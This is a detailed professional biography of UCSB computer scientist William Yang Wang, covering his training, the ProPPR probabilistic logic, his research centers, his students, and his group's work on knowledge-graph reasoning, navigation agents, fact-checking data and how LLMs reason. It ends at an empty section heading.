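# William Yang Wang: A Professional Biography

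## Who is William Yang Wang, and how was he trained?

William Yang Wang is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), where he holds the Mellichamp chair in artificial intelligence and directs the natural language processing group and the Center for Responsible Machine Learning. He founded and runs ChipAgents, a company that builds AI agents for chip design. He trained in speech and language technology and wrote his doctoral thesis on how computers can reason with logical rules over very large collections of facts.

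Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of AI that deals with human language, including tasks such as answering questions, translating and writing text. Much of the field now works with large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word and then used for many tasks. Wang was a student before LLMs became dominant, when researchers often gave programs knowledge about the world by storing facts explicitly. One way to store them is a knowledge graph, which represents things as points and the relations between them as labelled links. For example, a link labelled "plays for" might join an athlete to a team. Programs that build these graphs by extracting facts from web pages miss many facts and get others wrong, so answering a question usually requires inferring missing links.

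Statistical relational learning is a family of methods for doing this by combining logical rules about related things with probabilities learned from data. For example, the rule "friends come from the same place" has exceptions, but it is still useful if a program can learn how much weight to give it. Many language tasks, from classifying text to extracting facts from it, can be treated as logical inference. However, Wang and Cohen (2016) said in their tutorial, *Scalable Statistical Relational Learning for NLP*, that most probabilistic logics were too inefficient for large versions of those tasks.

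### Shenzhen and Columbia

Wang studied computer science at Shenzhen University from 2005 to 2009 and earned a B.Eng., according to the CV Wang posts at UCSB. A profile from Columbia University's speech group also lists a software engineering internship at Microsoft in 2008 and a research assistantship in 2008 and 2009 at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

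He then did a master's degree at Columbia from 2009 to 2011, advised by Kathleen McKeown in the NLP group and Julia Hirschberg in the speech group. He and McKeown wrote a 2010 paper on automatically detecting vandalism in Wikipedia, using models of syntax and meaning built from web text. He also worked with Hirschberg, Fadi Biadsy and Andrew Rosenberg on detecting from a recording whether a speaker is drunk. Their 2011 paper used the sounds themselves, the order in which they occur, and prosody (the pitch and rhythm of speech). In his talks on the subject, Wang presented the work as an application of methods for identifying accents. Both tasks involve detecting how a voice departs from some norm.

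He spent the summer of 2010 working on spoken dialogue at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. Little of this work had to do with logic, but like his later work, it dealt with messy data.

### Carnegie Mellon

Wang entered the Ph.D. program at Carnegie Mellon in September 2011 as an R. K. Mellon Presidential Fellow and at first continued to work on speech and dialogue. His first-year advisers were Justine Cassell and Alan W Black, and he published "Love ya, jerkface" with them, a paper on building positive (and impolite) relationships with teenagers in conversation. He spent much of 2012 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond under Dan Bohus, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, studying how to collect sentences for language systems from online crowd workers.

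In January 2013 he changed advisers to William Cohen in the Machine Learning Department. Cohen, a past president of the International Machine Learning Society, describes statistical relational learning as a long-standing interest. The change determined the subject of Wang's thesis. By May he, Cohen and Kathryn Mazaitis had a working language, ProPPR, which they introduced in *Programming with Personalized PageRank* (Wang, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2013). The paper received a best paper honorable mention at that year's Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM), one of three such awards among 848 submissions.

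### How ProPPR works

Wang, Mazaitis and Cohen open their slides for *Programming with Personalized PageRank* with the rule that if P1 and P2 are friends, and P2 comes from Y, then P1 comes from Y. P1 and P2 stand for any people, and Y for any place. A program normally has to replace them with actual people and places, a step called grounding, before it can calculate a probability.

In a Markov logic network, a widely used probabilistic logic and the main competing method in these papers, grounding creates one node for every statement that could be true. A relation among k things in a database of n things therefore needs n to the power k nodes. Friendship relates two people, so the network needs a million nodes for a thousand people, each for a statement such as "Ann is a friend of Bob", and a trillion for a million people. Nearly all of those nodes concern strangers who are irrelevant to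 where Ann comes from.

ProPPR builds only the part of the network near the question. It is based on Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s, which treats a question as a list of things to prove. Applying a rule or looking up a fact produces a new list, and when the list is empty, the program has a proof and an answer. These lists and the steps between them form a graph. Prolog searches the graph and returns the first answer it finds, while ProPPR runs a random walk over the graph and scores each answer by the share of time the walk spends on it.

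At every step, the walk jumps back to the question with probability α. This makes it a version of PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It is called "personalized" because every jump leads back to the question. The walk reaches a depth of d steps with probability at most (1 − α)^d, so a long chain of reasoning counts for less than a short one.

In an invented example, Ann lists two friends, Bob and Carla. The database records that Bob comes from Peru. It has no origin for Carla, but she lists one friend, Dev, who comes from Chile. Ann therefore has two candidate answers, Peru through Bob and Chile through Carla and Dev. If α is 0.2, both friendships have equal weight, and we leave out the bookkeeping steps of the full proof, the walk goes from the question to Bob or Carla with probability 0.4 each. Once it reaches an answer, it stays there until the next restart.

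| Where the walk is | Share of time, equal weights | Share of time, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The question about Ann | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Bob's origin | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Carla's origin | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Dev's origin | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| Answer: Peru | 0.320 | 0.160 |
| Answer: Chile | 0.256 | 0.384 |

Dividing each answer's share by the total for both answers gives Peru 0.56 and Chile 0.44. Peru scores higher only because its proof is one step shorter.

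The right-hand column shows the effect of learning. Each rule has features, which can name the particular things involved, and each feature has a weight that starts at about 1. The chance of taking a step is proportional to the exponential of its weight. Suppose that Carla is Ann's cousin, Bob is a classmate, and relatives are the better guide in the training examples. Raising the weight for relatives from 1.0 to 2.1 makes the step to Carla three times as likely as the step to Bob, because e^1.1 is about 3. If the restart chance stays at 0.2, Chile's score is now 0.71.

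To find such weights, the training program takes questions with known right and wrong answers and minimizes this quantity, here in the version that Wang, Mazaitis and colleagues (2014) gave in *Efficient Inference and Learning in a Large Knowledge Base*:

−Σ log p(right answer) − Σ log(1 − p(wrong answer)) + μ‖w‖²

Here p is the walk's score for an answer, and the last term penalizes large weights. The program adjusts the weights a little after each example. Since every question has its own small graph, many processors can work at once.

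The graph can still grow large, because in a well-connected database a few links soon lead to everything. To guarantee that it stays small, Wang and his coauthors adapted an algorithm by Reid Andersen, Fan Chung and Kevin Lang. The algorithm starts with one unit of unsettled probability at the question. It then finds a node whose unsettled probability, divided by its number of neighbors, exceeds a tolerance ε. It adds a fraction α of that node's unsettled probability to the node's score, spreads the rest over the node and its neighbors, and repeats until no node exceeds the tolerance.

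Handling a node with N neighbors settles more than α × ε × N of the single unit available. The nodes handled therefore have at most 1/(αε) neighbors in total, which also limits the graph to that many links. With α at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, as in the largest experiments, the limit is 1,000 links, whether the database holds ten thousand people or a million.

This reduces accuracy. The error at a node can be as large as ε times its number of neighbors, so the guarantee is weak for very well-connected nodes. Wang and colleagues also caution that the errors add up when many separate proofs lead to the same answer.

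### What the experiments found

The 2013 tests used Cora, a set of 1,295 bibliography entries that refer to 132 distinct papers. The task was to work out which entries cite the same paper. Running the random walk until it settled took 819 seconds for 52 questions. The approximate method matched its accuracy in 116 seconds and nearly matched it in 75. A looser tolerance, ε, cut the time to 28 seconds but lost almost half the accuracy. As the database grew from 16 entities to 256, ProPPR's running time stayed flat, while one standard method for Markov logic networks ran about 1,000 times slower on the larger database.

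The papers report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. On matching citations, ProPPR scored 0.68 before training and 0.80 after. The best Markov logic network the team ran scored 0.52. That gap overstates ProPPR's advantage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce some complicated heuristics the network's inventors had used, and that the inventors' published figures beat ProPPR's on citations and authors. ProPPR beat those figures only on publication venues.

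The 2014 paper, published in the journal *Machine Learning* the following year, moved to a problem of realistic size. Ni Lao of Google and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon joined as authors. The data came from NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a system that continuously extracts facts from web pages. The team trained ProPPR on a snapshot of NELL's knowledge base and tested it on facts that NELL added later. They used subsets built around three seeds, "Google", "The Beatles" and "Baseball", the largest of which had a million entities each.

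The rules came from an earlier program by Lao and Cohen, which finds chains of links that predict another link. For example, an athlete probably plays the same sport as their team, and a team probably plays the same sport as its athletes. Each rule in that program could use only stored facts. ProPPR let the rules use each other's conclusions, so a guess about a team could support a guess about an athlete, and vice versa.

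With a million entities, training took less than two minutes on one processor and less than 20 seconds on 16. Simple rules that only looked up stored facts gave an AUC of 0.70. Adding the chains raised it to about 0.945, letting the rules call each other raised it to 0.955, and a larger set of about 1,000 rules reached 0.964. Most of the improvement therefore came from better rules rather than from the joint reasoning that the paper emphasizes. The three subsets also overlap heavily at this size, because NELL held little more than a million linked entities, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. NELL also extracted the test facts, and its extractions are sometimes wrong.

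The evidence on speed is much stronger. With a thousand entities and the same simple rules, ProPPR trained in one to three seconds, while Markov logic networks took between 16 minutes and almost two and a half hours. The team could not train the networks on anything larger. The networks were more accurate with those simple rules, scoring up to 0.83 on the Google subset against ProPPR's 0.57. ProPPR's score rose to 0.90 once it had the chains, but the team could not train the networks on those rules at all. ProPPR seems to have won because it was fast enough to use rules that the networks could not.

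ProPPR's developers acknowledge its trade-offs. It accepts only rules of the form "if these things hold, then this holds", a narrower language than Markov logic. Its scores are good for ranking answers but poor as probabilities, because the walk spends very little time at any one answer. Extra processors helped less on the largest problems, where they competed to update the same weights. In 2014, the version in the journal paper still needed a person or another program to supply the rules.

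### The last student years

Wang next had ProPPR find the rules too. The method starts from templates that leave the relations blank, such as "X has some relation to Y if X has a second relation to Z and Z has a third to Y", and gives each way of filling in the blanks its own weight. Learning the weights is then a way of choosing the rules. Wang, Mazaitis and Cohen reported in *ProPPR*, a short 2014 summary, that this method beat the rule learner in the standard Markov logic software on several data sets, including two drawn from NELL. *TensorLog* (Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis, 2020) describes a later system in which Cohen's group rebuilt the idea on neural-network software.

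Two of Wang's student prizes were for work outside his thesis. His 2013 paper with Yun-Nung Chen, the first author, and Alexander Rudnicky won the best student paper award at ASRU, a workshop on speech recognition and understanding, out of 172 submissions. It was about how a spoken dialogue system can learn, without labelled examples, what information it needs from a user. In 2015 he and Diyi Yang sorted tweets tagged #petpeeve by type of annoying behavior. Their data won one of the first two Notable Data Set awards at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference that had 1,300 submissions that year. That summer he worked with Amanda Stent, Dragomir Radev and Yashar Mehdad on timelines that combine news stories and images, as an intern at Yahoo! Labs in New York.

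The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *William Yang Wang* lists his 2016 thesis as "Learning to Reason with a Scalable Probabilistic Logic". Mitchell, Horvitz and the data-mining researcher Christos Faloutsos sat on the committee with Cohen. Between November 2015 and April 2016, Wang gave a job talk at ten American institutions. In the abstract for the Rutgers talk, *Scalable Learning and Reasoning for Large Knowledge Graphs*, Wang (2016) argued that it was a good time to close the gap between symbolic and statistical AI because so much relational data was now in digital form. He had given the same talk at Santa Barbara on March 16, and he started there as an assistant professor in June.

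## What has he built at UC Santa Barbara?

Wang spent five years as an assistant professor of computer science at UCSB before the university promoted him to associate professor in 2021. According to his homepage, *William Wang*, he became a full professor in August 2023, only seven years after he started.

In his first academic year, he taught beyond the probabilistic logic of his thesis, with an undergraduate introduction to NLP and a graduate course on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for language. Over the next few years, he built a research group, founded a center for responsible machine learning, and helped start an initiative that brings together computer scientists, psychologists, and economists.

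### The NLP group

Wang has directed UCSB's NLP group since 2016. UC Santa Barbara says the group's subjects include information extraction, knowledge graphs, dialogue systems, summarization, and combining language with images. Shiyu Chang and Lei Li have also worked on language in the department.

On his homepage, Wang lists 18 Ph.D. graduates and three postdoctoral researchers he mentored. Eleven of the graduates finished in 2024 or 2025, so the group must have been large in the years before. At least three more students, Kexun Zhang, Deepak Nathani and Gyuwan Kim, were still working toward doctorates when he wrote his 2025 CV.

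The group publishes a great deal. It had 12 papers accepted at EMNLP in 2022, and Wang's CV lists 37 peer-reviewed papers for 2024. Wang also writes there that the group ranked in the top eight in America for NLP from 2018 to 2022, according to CSRankings. That website ranks universities by counting their faculty's papers at selected conferences and splitting the credit for each paper among its authors. This is a fair guide to how much a department publishes at good conferences but a poor guide to how much the work matters. The ranking also includes papers by Wang's colleagues.

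Wang reports in his CV that he has raised more than $20 million in research funding. He gives no amounts for individual grants, so it is hard to tell how much came from government and how much from companies, but both appear often in the list. The government money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Army and the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence services. The companies include Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and JP Morgan. In 2018, for example, Intel supported work on tools for healthy online conversations, and Facebook supported work on translation for languages with little training data.

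### The Mellichamp chair

Wang holds the Duncan and Suzanne Mellichamp Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Designs. It is an endowed chair, a professorship supported by a private gift that the university normally invests to provide lasting income. Universities use such chairs to recruit and keep faculty. Duncan Mellichamp helped create UCSB's chemical engineering department, and Suzanne Mellichamp taught school for 30 years. They had established 16 chairs at the university by 2018, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Evolving and Rewarding Partnership*.

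Twelve of those chairs are grouped into three clusters of four, and each cluster supports one academic area for 15 years. The campus then chooses a new area and reallocates the chairs. The first cluster went to systems biology in 2003–2004. As its term ran out, the executive vice chancellor asked the faculty to propose a new area. In the memo, *Call for Pre-Proposals, Cluster IV, Duncan and Suzanne Mellichamp Academic Initiative Professorships*, Marshall (2018) wrote that the program was meant for "program builders" as well as outstanding researchers. By October 2018 the university had chosen "mind and machine intelligence".

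The holder of the chair was therefore expected to build something. Wang also received it early, while he was still an assistant professor, although UCSB describes the clusters as being for "distinguished mid-career faculty". The cluster has four chairs, but only Wang and the psychologist Miguel Eckstein appear under it in an undated UC Santa Barbara list of endowed chairs.

Wang dates the chair to 2019 on his homepage and to 2020 in his CV. An appointment during the 2019–2020 academic year would explain both dates and fit with the initiative's opening in February 2020.

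### Mind and machine intelligence

Wang and Eckstein launched the Mind and Machine Intelligence Initiative together, as ICB's *New Academic Initiative* (2020) reported. (ICB is a UCSB research institute in which both lead projects.) Eckstein studies how people search a scene, recognize faces and direct their attention. The initiative has four aims:

- using knowledge of human minds to improve machines;
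- using AI to study human thought;
- working out how people and machines can best make decisions together;
- studying how using machines changes the way people think.

Breast screening is one example of the third aim. A program can mark the regions of a three-dimensional scan that might contain cancer so a radiologist can concentrate on them. How well this works depends on what the program and the radiologist each tend to miss.

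UC Santa Barbara's *Our Machines, Our Selves* describes the workshop and two public lectures that opened the initiative. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that machines might need to learn to use analogies before they could grasp meaning. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that automation usually removes tasks rather than whole jobs, and that aging populations would need more automation.

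Wang writes in his CV that he "co-directs" this initiative, and the UCSB Mind and Machine Intelligence Initiative's *Directory* lists him as one of three directors, with Eckstein and the economist Max Farrell. They come from the three departments at the center of the project. Wang and Eckstein have also done research together. In a 2024 paper in *Current Biology*, they and Sudhanshu Srivastava studied how something like covert attention, the ability to shift focus without moving one's eyes, emerges in neural networks that process images.

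### The Center for Responsible Machine Learning

Wang opened the center with a one-day summit on October 4, 2019. More than 120 people attended, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Leading the Charge*. Omer Reingold of Stanford spoke on algorithmic fairness, or whether programs treat different people and groups justly. Lucila Ohno-Machado of UC San Diego spoke on protecting the privacy of biomedical data. Scientists from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel and Evidation Health, a health data company, joined an industry panel.

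The center aims to connect technical research on AI with its effects on society. Its stated concerns are fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability, along with law, policy and the energy that models use. In January 2020 it opened a lecture series with a talk by Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas on robots that learn language by talking with people. A year later Evidation Health became a founding member, with plans to work on privacy in machine learning that uses personal health data.

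In his CV, Wang describes a center for more than 60 faculty from more than 20 departments. The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *Affiliated Faculty* roughly matches this, with 64 names from about 20 departments and programs. Nearly half of these people work in computer science or electrical and computer engineering, and the rest include scholars of art, English, Black studies and political science. The list still includes at least one professor who left UCSB in 2023, so the number of active members is probably smaller.

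Amazon has been a visible supporter. Amazon Science's *Amazon gift supports studies in responsible AI at University of California* calls the gift "substantial" but gives no amount. The announcement is undated but probably from late 2021. The money paid for a year-long graduate fellowship in NLP, four smaller fellowships in statistics and a one-year diversity scholarship for an undergraduate in computer science. It also helped fund the annual summit.

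So the center takes money from a company whose products fall within its subject. The spending Amazon described went to students and an event, which leaves less room for influence than a contract for particular research would. Sharon Levy, a student of Wang's who benefited, said the support gave her flexibility in choosing projects.

The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning held a summit every year from 2019 to 2024. Some themes were close to its founding purpose, such as social good in 2021 and responsible generative AI in 2023, while others were broader, such as AI and materials in 2024. The center's list of these meetings, *Responsible Machine Learning Summit*, has none for 2025.

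The next one, on January 23, 2026, was about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The program included Jiantao Jiao of Nvidia on training agents whose work can be checked, and the Nobel laureate Michel Devoret on quantum circuits. Diyi Yang, Wang's coauthor on the #petpeeve tweets paper and now at Stanford, was scheduled to speak about whether AI should automate people's work or assist with it. Wang's company, ChipAgents, was a sponsor, and one of its engineers was scheduled to give a short talk. UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *CRML Agentic AI Summit 2026* does not list Wang as an organizer or speaker.

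Most of the center's documented work consists of meetings, lectures and support for students. Its news pages also report large grants to affiliated professors, such as $1.5 million from the National Institutes of Health for Michael Beyeler's work on artificial vision. That money supports Beyeler's own lab, so it is little evidence of what the center has achieved.

### Who has directed the center?

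Three people named Wang have led the center, which may be one reason descriptions of its leadership differ. William Wang was the founding director. Yu-Xiang Wang, who works on the mathematics of machine learning and on data privacy, was co-director by the 2019 summit. In *Yu-Xiang Wang*, he describes himself as a co-founder of the center and dates his time at UCSB to 2018–2023. He is now at UC San Diego.

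Some university biographies list William Wang as "co-director" of both the center and the NLP group. For the center, the title fits the years when he and Yu-Xiang Wang shared the role, although the summit programs for 2019 and 2022 list William Wang as "director". The biographies do not name a second director of the NLP group.

The center has since gained another director, Xin Eric Wang, a former doctoral student of William Wang who returned to UCSB as an assistant professor after a period at UC Santa Cruz. UC Santa Barbara's *Xin (Eric) Wang* and his own website both list him as the center's director, and he helped organize the 2026 summit. William Wang's homepage still gives his term as "2019–present", and the College of Engineering still calls him director. The two men may share the post, but it seems more likely that William Wang has handed it over and the older pages are out of date.

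### What his awards recognize

Most of Wang's main awards are for researchers early in their careers. In 2018 he won a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in 2021 a CAREER award from the NSF, which expects winners to combine research with teaching. Both are research grants for junior faculty. In 2020 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* put him on its "AI's 10 to Watch" list of promising young researchers. In 2024 he won the Pierre-Simon Laplace Early Career Technical Achievement Award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society, whose field includes speech processing, where he began.

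The British Computer Society's Karen Spärck Jones Award, which he won in 2022, honors work in NLP and information retrieval, the science behind search engines. Spärck Jones was a pioneer of both. Wang told UC Santa Barbara, in *Computer scientist William Wang receives Karen Spärck Jones Award*, that her method for judging which words matter in a document was among the first algorithms he programmed as a student. The method, TF-IDF, gives each word a score. In its basic form the score is:

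tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose "the" appears in every document in a collection of 1,000. N / df is then 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the word's score is zero. If "anglerfish" appears in only 10 documents, N / df is 100, whose logarithm in base 10 is 2. A document that uses the word three times then scores 6 for it. At the time of the award, Wang and his students were combining TF-IDF with newer methods in a system that draws on a large collection of documents to give long answers to questions.

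The Computing Research Association gave Wang its 2023 award for mentoring undergraduates in research. Levy began working with him during her bachelor's and master's degrees at UCSB and stayed for a doctorate. Another undergraduate, Daniel Spokoyny, won an NSF graduate fellowship and went on to a Ph.D. at Carnegie Mellon.

### Students and collaborators

Several of Wang's former students and postdocs now run research groups of their own.

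| Name | Time with Wang | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Mai ElSherief | Ph.D., 2019 | Assistant professor, Northeastern |
| Xin Eric Wang | Ph.D., 2020 | Assistant professor, UCSB |
| Wenhu Chen | Ph.D., 2021 | Assistant professor, Waterloo |
| Wenhan Xiong | Ph.D., 2021 | Research scientist, xAI |
| Zhiyu Chen | Ph.D., 2022 | Assistant professor, UT Dallas |
| Sharon Levy | Ph.D., 2023 | Assistant professor, Rutgers |
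| Liangming Pan | Postdoc, 2023–2024 | Assistant professor, Arizona |
| Tsu-Jui Fu | Ph.D., 2024 | Research scientist, Apple |
| Jiachen Li | Ph.D., 2025 | Research scientist, xAI |
| Yujie Lu | Ph.D., 2025 | Research scientist, Meta |

William Wang's homepage is the source for all of these posts except Xin Eric Wang's, and some of its entries may be old. In November 2026 it still listed Xin Eric Wang at Santa Cruz. He is also head of research at Simular, which builds agents that operate computers. In 2019 he shared the best student paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, with William Wang and others.

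Five of the seven students who finished by 2023 became professors, while nine of the eleven who have finished since went to companies. Industry demand for people who can build LLMs is one likely reason, though recent graduates have also had less time to find faculty jobs.

Many of Wang's closest collaborators are people he trained. Pan coauthored 12 of the 47 papers from 2024 and early 2025 in Wang's CV, and Wenhu Chen coauthored six. Lei Li, a former faculty colleague, coauthored seven. Xin Eric Wang has written at least 11 papers with William Wang since 2023, four of them also with Eckstein. Eckstein and William Wang co-advised Lu's doctorate.

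## What has his research group found?

Much of the research from Wang's group continues his thesis work on how a program can combine known facts to infer a missing one. In 2017 the group trained an agent to find useful chains of links in a knowledge graph. In later papers, the group argued that LLMs do something similar with the text they train on. The group has also studied how well programs follow directions, check facts and judge their own work.

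### DeepPath: learning which links to follow

Lao and Cohen's program, which supplied ProPPR's rules, found chains of links by random walks. A random walk follows useful and useless links alike, and it slows down at things with very many neighbors, such as a country linked to all its citizens. *DeepPath* (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) replaced the random walk with an agent that learns which links to follow by reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding actions that lead to good outcomes.

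For example, to learn how to predict which team an athlete plays for, the agent starts at an athlete whose team is already known and tries to reach that team without using any "plays for" link. One route it found runs from the athlete to a home stadium and then to the team that plays there. That route becomes a rule for predicting other athletes' teams.

The agent's state at each step has two parts:

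(e_current, e_target − e_current)

Each e is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents one thing in the graph. A method called TransE produces the embeddings so that adding a thing's numbers to a link's numbers gives roughly the numbers of the thing the link leads to. The state therefore encodes the agent's position and the difference between that position and the target.

An action is a choice of which type of link to follow. One of the test graphs had 200 types, and the agent could also follow each one backwards, so it had 400 choices at every step. A small neural network turns the state into a probability for each choice. If there is no link of the chosen type at that point, the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty.

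The reward for a route has three parts:

- accuracy, which is +1 if the route reaches the target and −1 if it does not;
- efficiency, which is 1 divided by the number of links;
- diversity, which is minus the average similarity between this route and those already found.

For example, if the parts had equal weight, a successful route with two links and an average similarity of 0.6 would earn 1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Without the diversity term, the agent tends to keep finding near-copies of the same route.

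With 400 choices per step, an untrained agent almost never reaches the target, so it has nothing to learn from. Xiong and colleagues first trained the agent to copy routes found by an ordinary search. Because that search favors short routes, they made the search pass through a randomly chosen point.

They tested the agent on part of Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, and on part of NELL, the web-reading system from Wang's student years. For each of 32 link types, they removed every link of that type, trained on some of the removed links and tested on the rest. They ranked each right answer against about ten wrong ones. The score below is mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

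| Method | Freebase | NELL |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks (Lao and Cohen) | 0.541 | 0.675 |
| TransE | 0.532 | 0.737 |
| TransR | 0.540 | 0.789 |
| DeepPath | 0.572 | 0.796 |

DeepPath clearly beat random walks on NELL. It also needed far fewer rules, about 20 per link type against 137, among the types for which Xiong and colleagues counted them. However, it barely beat TransR, which uses embeddings and no routes. It did worse where the graph offered few routes. For the link between a film and its writer, the agent found only four routes and scored 0.457, while random walks scored 0.601.

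Another limit is that the state includes the target, so the agent cannot answer a question whose answer is unknown. It can only find rules, which another program then applies. It also needs separate training for each link type. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes this kind of early training, arguing that copying preselected routes puts an agent in situations it would rarely reach by itself. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), later systems kept the reinforcement learning and added attention and memory.

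### Following directions through a building

The choice of reward was also central to *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which won the CVPR student prize in 2019. Xin Eric Wang did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. The researchers trained an agent to move through photographic models of real buildings by following directions in ordinary language, such as to go down the stairs and turn left. The agent chooses which way to move at each step. The data, Room-to-Room, has 7,189 routes and 21,567 written instructions that average 29 words.

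Rewarding the agent only for arriving causes two problems. An agent that wanders into the right room by luck gets the full reward, while one that follows the directions and stops slightly too early gets nothing. The team therefore added a "matching critic", a language model that reads the agent's route and estimates how probable the original instruction is, given that route. The full reward is:

R_outside + δ × p(instruction | route)

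R_outside measures how much closer each step brings the agent to the goal, plus 1 if the agent stops within three meters of it. The number δ sets the critic's weight.

To relate words to images, the agent keeps a summary of the route so far, uses it to select the relevant words in the instruction, and then uses those words to select the relevant part of the view.

With the critic, the agent can practice without being shown the right route or the destination. It tries several routes for one instruction, the critic picks the one that fits best, and the agent learns to imitate that route.

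The field's main measure discounts successful routes that are longer than necessary, so one twice as long as it needs to be counts as half a success. In unfamiliar buildings, the best earlier method scored 28% and the new agent scored 35%. Having the agent imitate its own best routes in the training buildings raised its score to 38%, mostly by shortening the average route from 15 meters to 12. The success rate, ignoring route length, stayed at 43%. A version of the earlier method that tried many routes before choosing one succeeded 53.5% of the time, but it walked an average of 1,257 meters and scored 1%.

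When the agent could practice in the test buildings beforehand, its success rate rose to 60.5%. Wang and colleagues caution that this result is not comparable with the others, though a household robot would have the same opportunity.

Removing the critic's reward modestly lowered the success rate in unfamiliar buildings, from 42.5% to 40.6% on a separate set of routes. The critic could also score a bad ending as highly as a good one. It gave 0.53 to a route that ended exactly at the goal and 0.54 to one where the agent failed to recognize a laundry room and ended 5.5 meters away.

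### Fact-checked political statements

Wang was the sole author of *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), which released LIAR, the group's best-known dataset from this period. It contains 12,836 short political statements that editors at the website PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Earlier public datasets of this kind had a few hundred statements at most, too few to train a program. LIAR also gives each statement's speaker, party, setting and subject. Wang's best program rated 27.4% of the test statements correctly, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating. Using the text alone gave 27.0%, so the extra information helped with only about five of the 1,283 test statements. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) later reviewed text-only results and found none above 34.5%. The low scores are unsurprising,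 because the wording of a claim about the economy rarely reveals whether it is true, and PolitiFact's editors had to look up the evidence.

### How LLMs learn a task from examples

By 2023 the group was studying LLMs themselves. In-context learning is an LLM's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. A prompt might contain two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", followed by a third for the model to label. The results depend heavily on which examples the prompt contains.

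Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, offered an explanation. (The first author is Xinyi Wang, who also led the papers on reasoning paths and memorization below.) They treat the task as a hidden variable, θ, which the model infers from the examples:

P(answer | examples, question) = ∫ P(answer | θ, question) × P(θ | examples, question) dθ

The prediction is thus an average over possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the examples. The team proved that no choice of examples can beat knowing the true task. In-context learning does equally well only when the examples leave no doubt about the task. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match those of real language.

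In a made-up case, a model's task is either "is this praise?" or "is this about a film?", and both are equally likely at first. The example "The acting was superb: yes" fits both tasks, so the odds stay at 50:50. "The soup was superb: yes" fits only the praise task. If the right answer has probability 0.9 under either task, the soup example raises the probability of the praise task to 0.9. The model must then answer for "The film was dull", where the right answer is "no". It gives "no" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the soup example, but only 0.5 after the acting example.

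This suggests choosing the examples that best reveal the task. The team did so with GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). For each task, they added ten new "words" to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the embeddings of these words until they helped the model predict the right labels, so that the words came to stand for θ. They then measured how strongly each of 100 candidate examples led the model to predict those words, and kept the top four.

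The same four examples worked in much larger models. Across eight GPT models and eight text classification datasets, they improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% relative to random examples. The advantage disappeared when the team replaced the learned words with random ones, which is good evidence that the learned words captured something about the task.

On grade-school math problems, examples chosen with a 7-billion-parameter model raised ChatGPT's score from 76.5% to 81.2%. The largest Llama 2 model's score rose from 50.2% to 54.3%, but simply choosing examples similar to each question gave 53.5%. These tests used only 200 questions, so a difference of one point is weak evidence.

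The method also scores each example separately, although some may work better together. Its success shows that it is useful to treat LLMs as if they infer a hidden variable, but does not prove that they literally do. The main tests used early GPT models that were not trained to follow instructions. Today's models can usually do such tasks from a plain description, so choosing examples carefully probably matters less.

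### Reasoning as a walk over a graph

As a student, Wang worked on a method that scored an answer by the random walks that reach it. *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2024) proposed that LLMs do something similar. An LLM's training text contains many short arguments that connect one idea to another. By learning to predict the next word, the model might learn to combine these arguments into conclusions that no single text contains.

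To test this, the team trained a small language model from scratch on random walks over knowledge graphs, including the NELL data from DeepPath. Every thing and link was a new symbol, so the model could not use the meanings of ordinary words. They then compared its predictions for missing links with a weighted sum over rules:

score(answer) = Σ weight(rule) × P(a walk following the rule reaches the answer)

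On the two smallest graphs, the model's predictions were closer to this sum than to a version that gave every rule the same weight. The model was as accurate as the weighted sum or more so. One likely reason is that the model can weight a rule by the starting point as well as the type of link, while the sum gives each rule a fixed weight. Training on walks of up to five links also gave much better results than training on isolated facts, though very long walks added noise.

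The team then applied the idea to written solutions to math and logic problems. They grouped similar steps from different solutions into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a point on a graph. A walk could follow one solution for a few steps and then jump to another that passed through the same cluster. They trained existing models for 500 training steps on these spliced solutions and 2,000 on the originals. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters averaged 55.3% accuracy on five sets of problems, compared with 52.7% when all 2,500 training steps used the originals. Three other models gained two to three points.

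The gains depended on the settings. When the team doubled the training on spliced solutions to 1,000 steps, the smaller Llama 2 model did slightly worse on math problems than it did with no splicing, probably because the splices sometimes change the subject abruptly. The team describes its account as one of many valid explanations of how LLMs reason, which seems right because the closest comparison used tiny graphs.

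### Reasoning or remembering?

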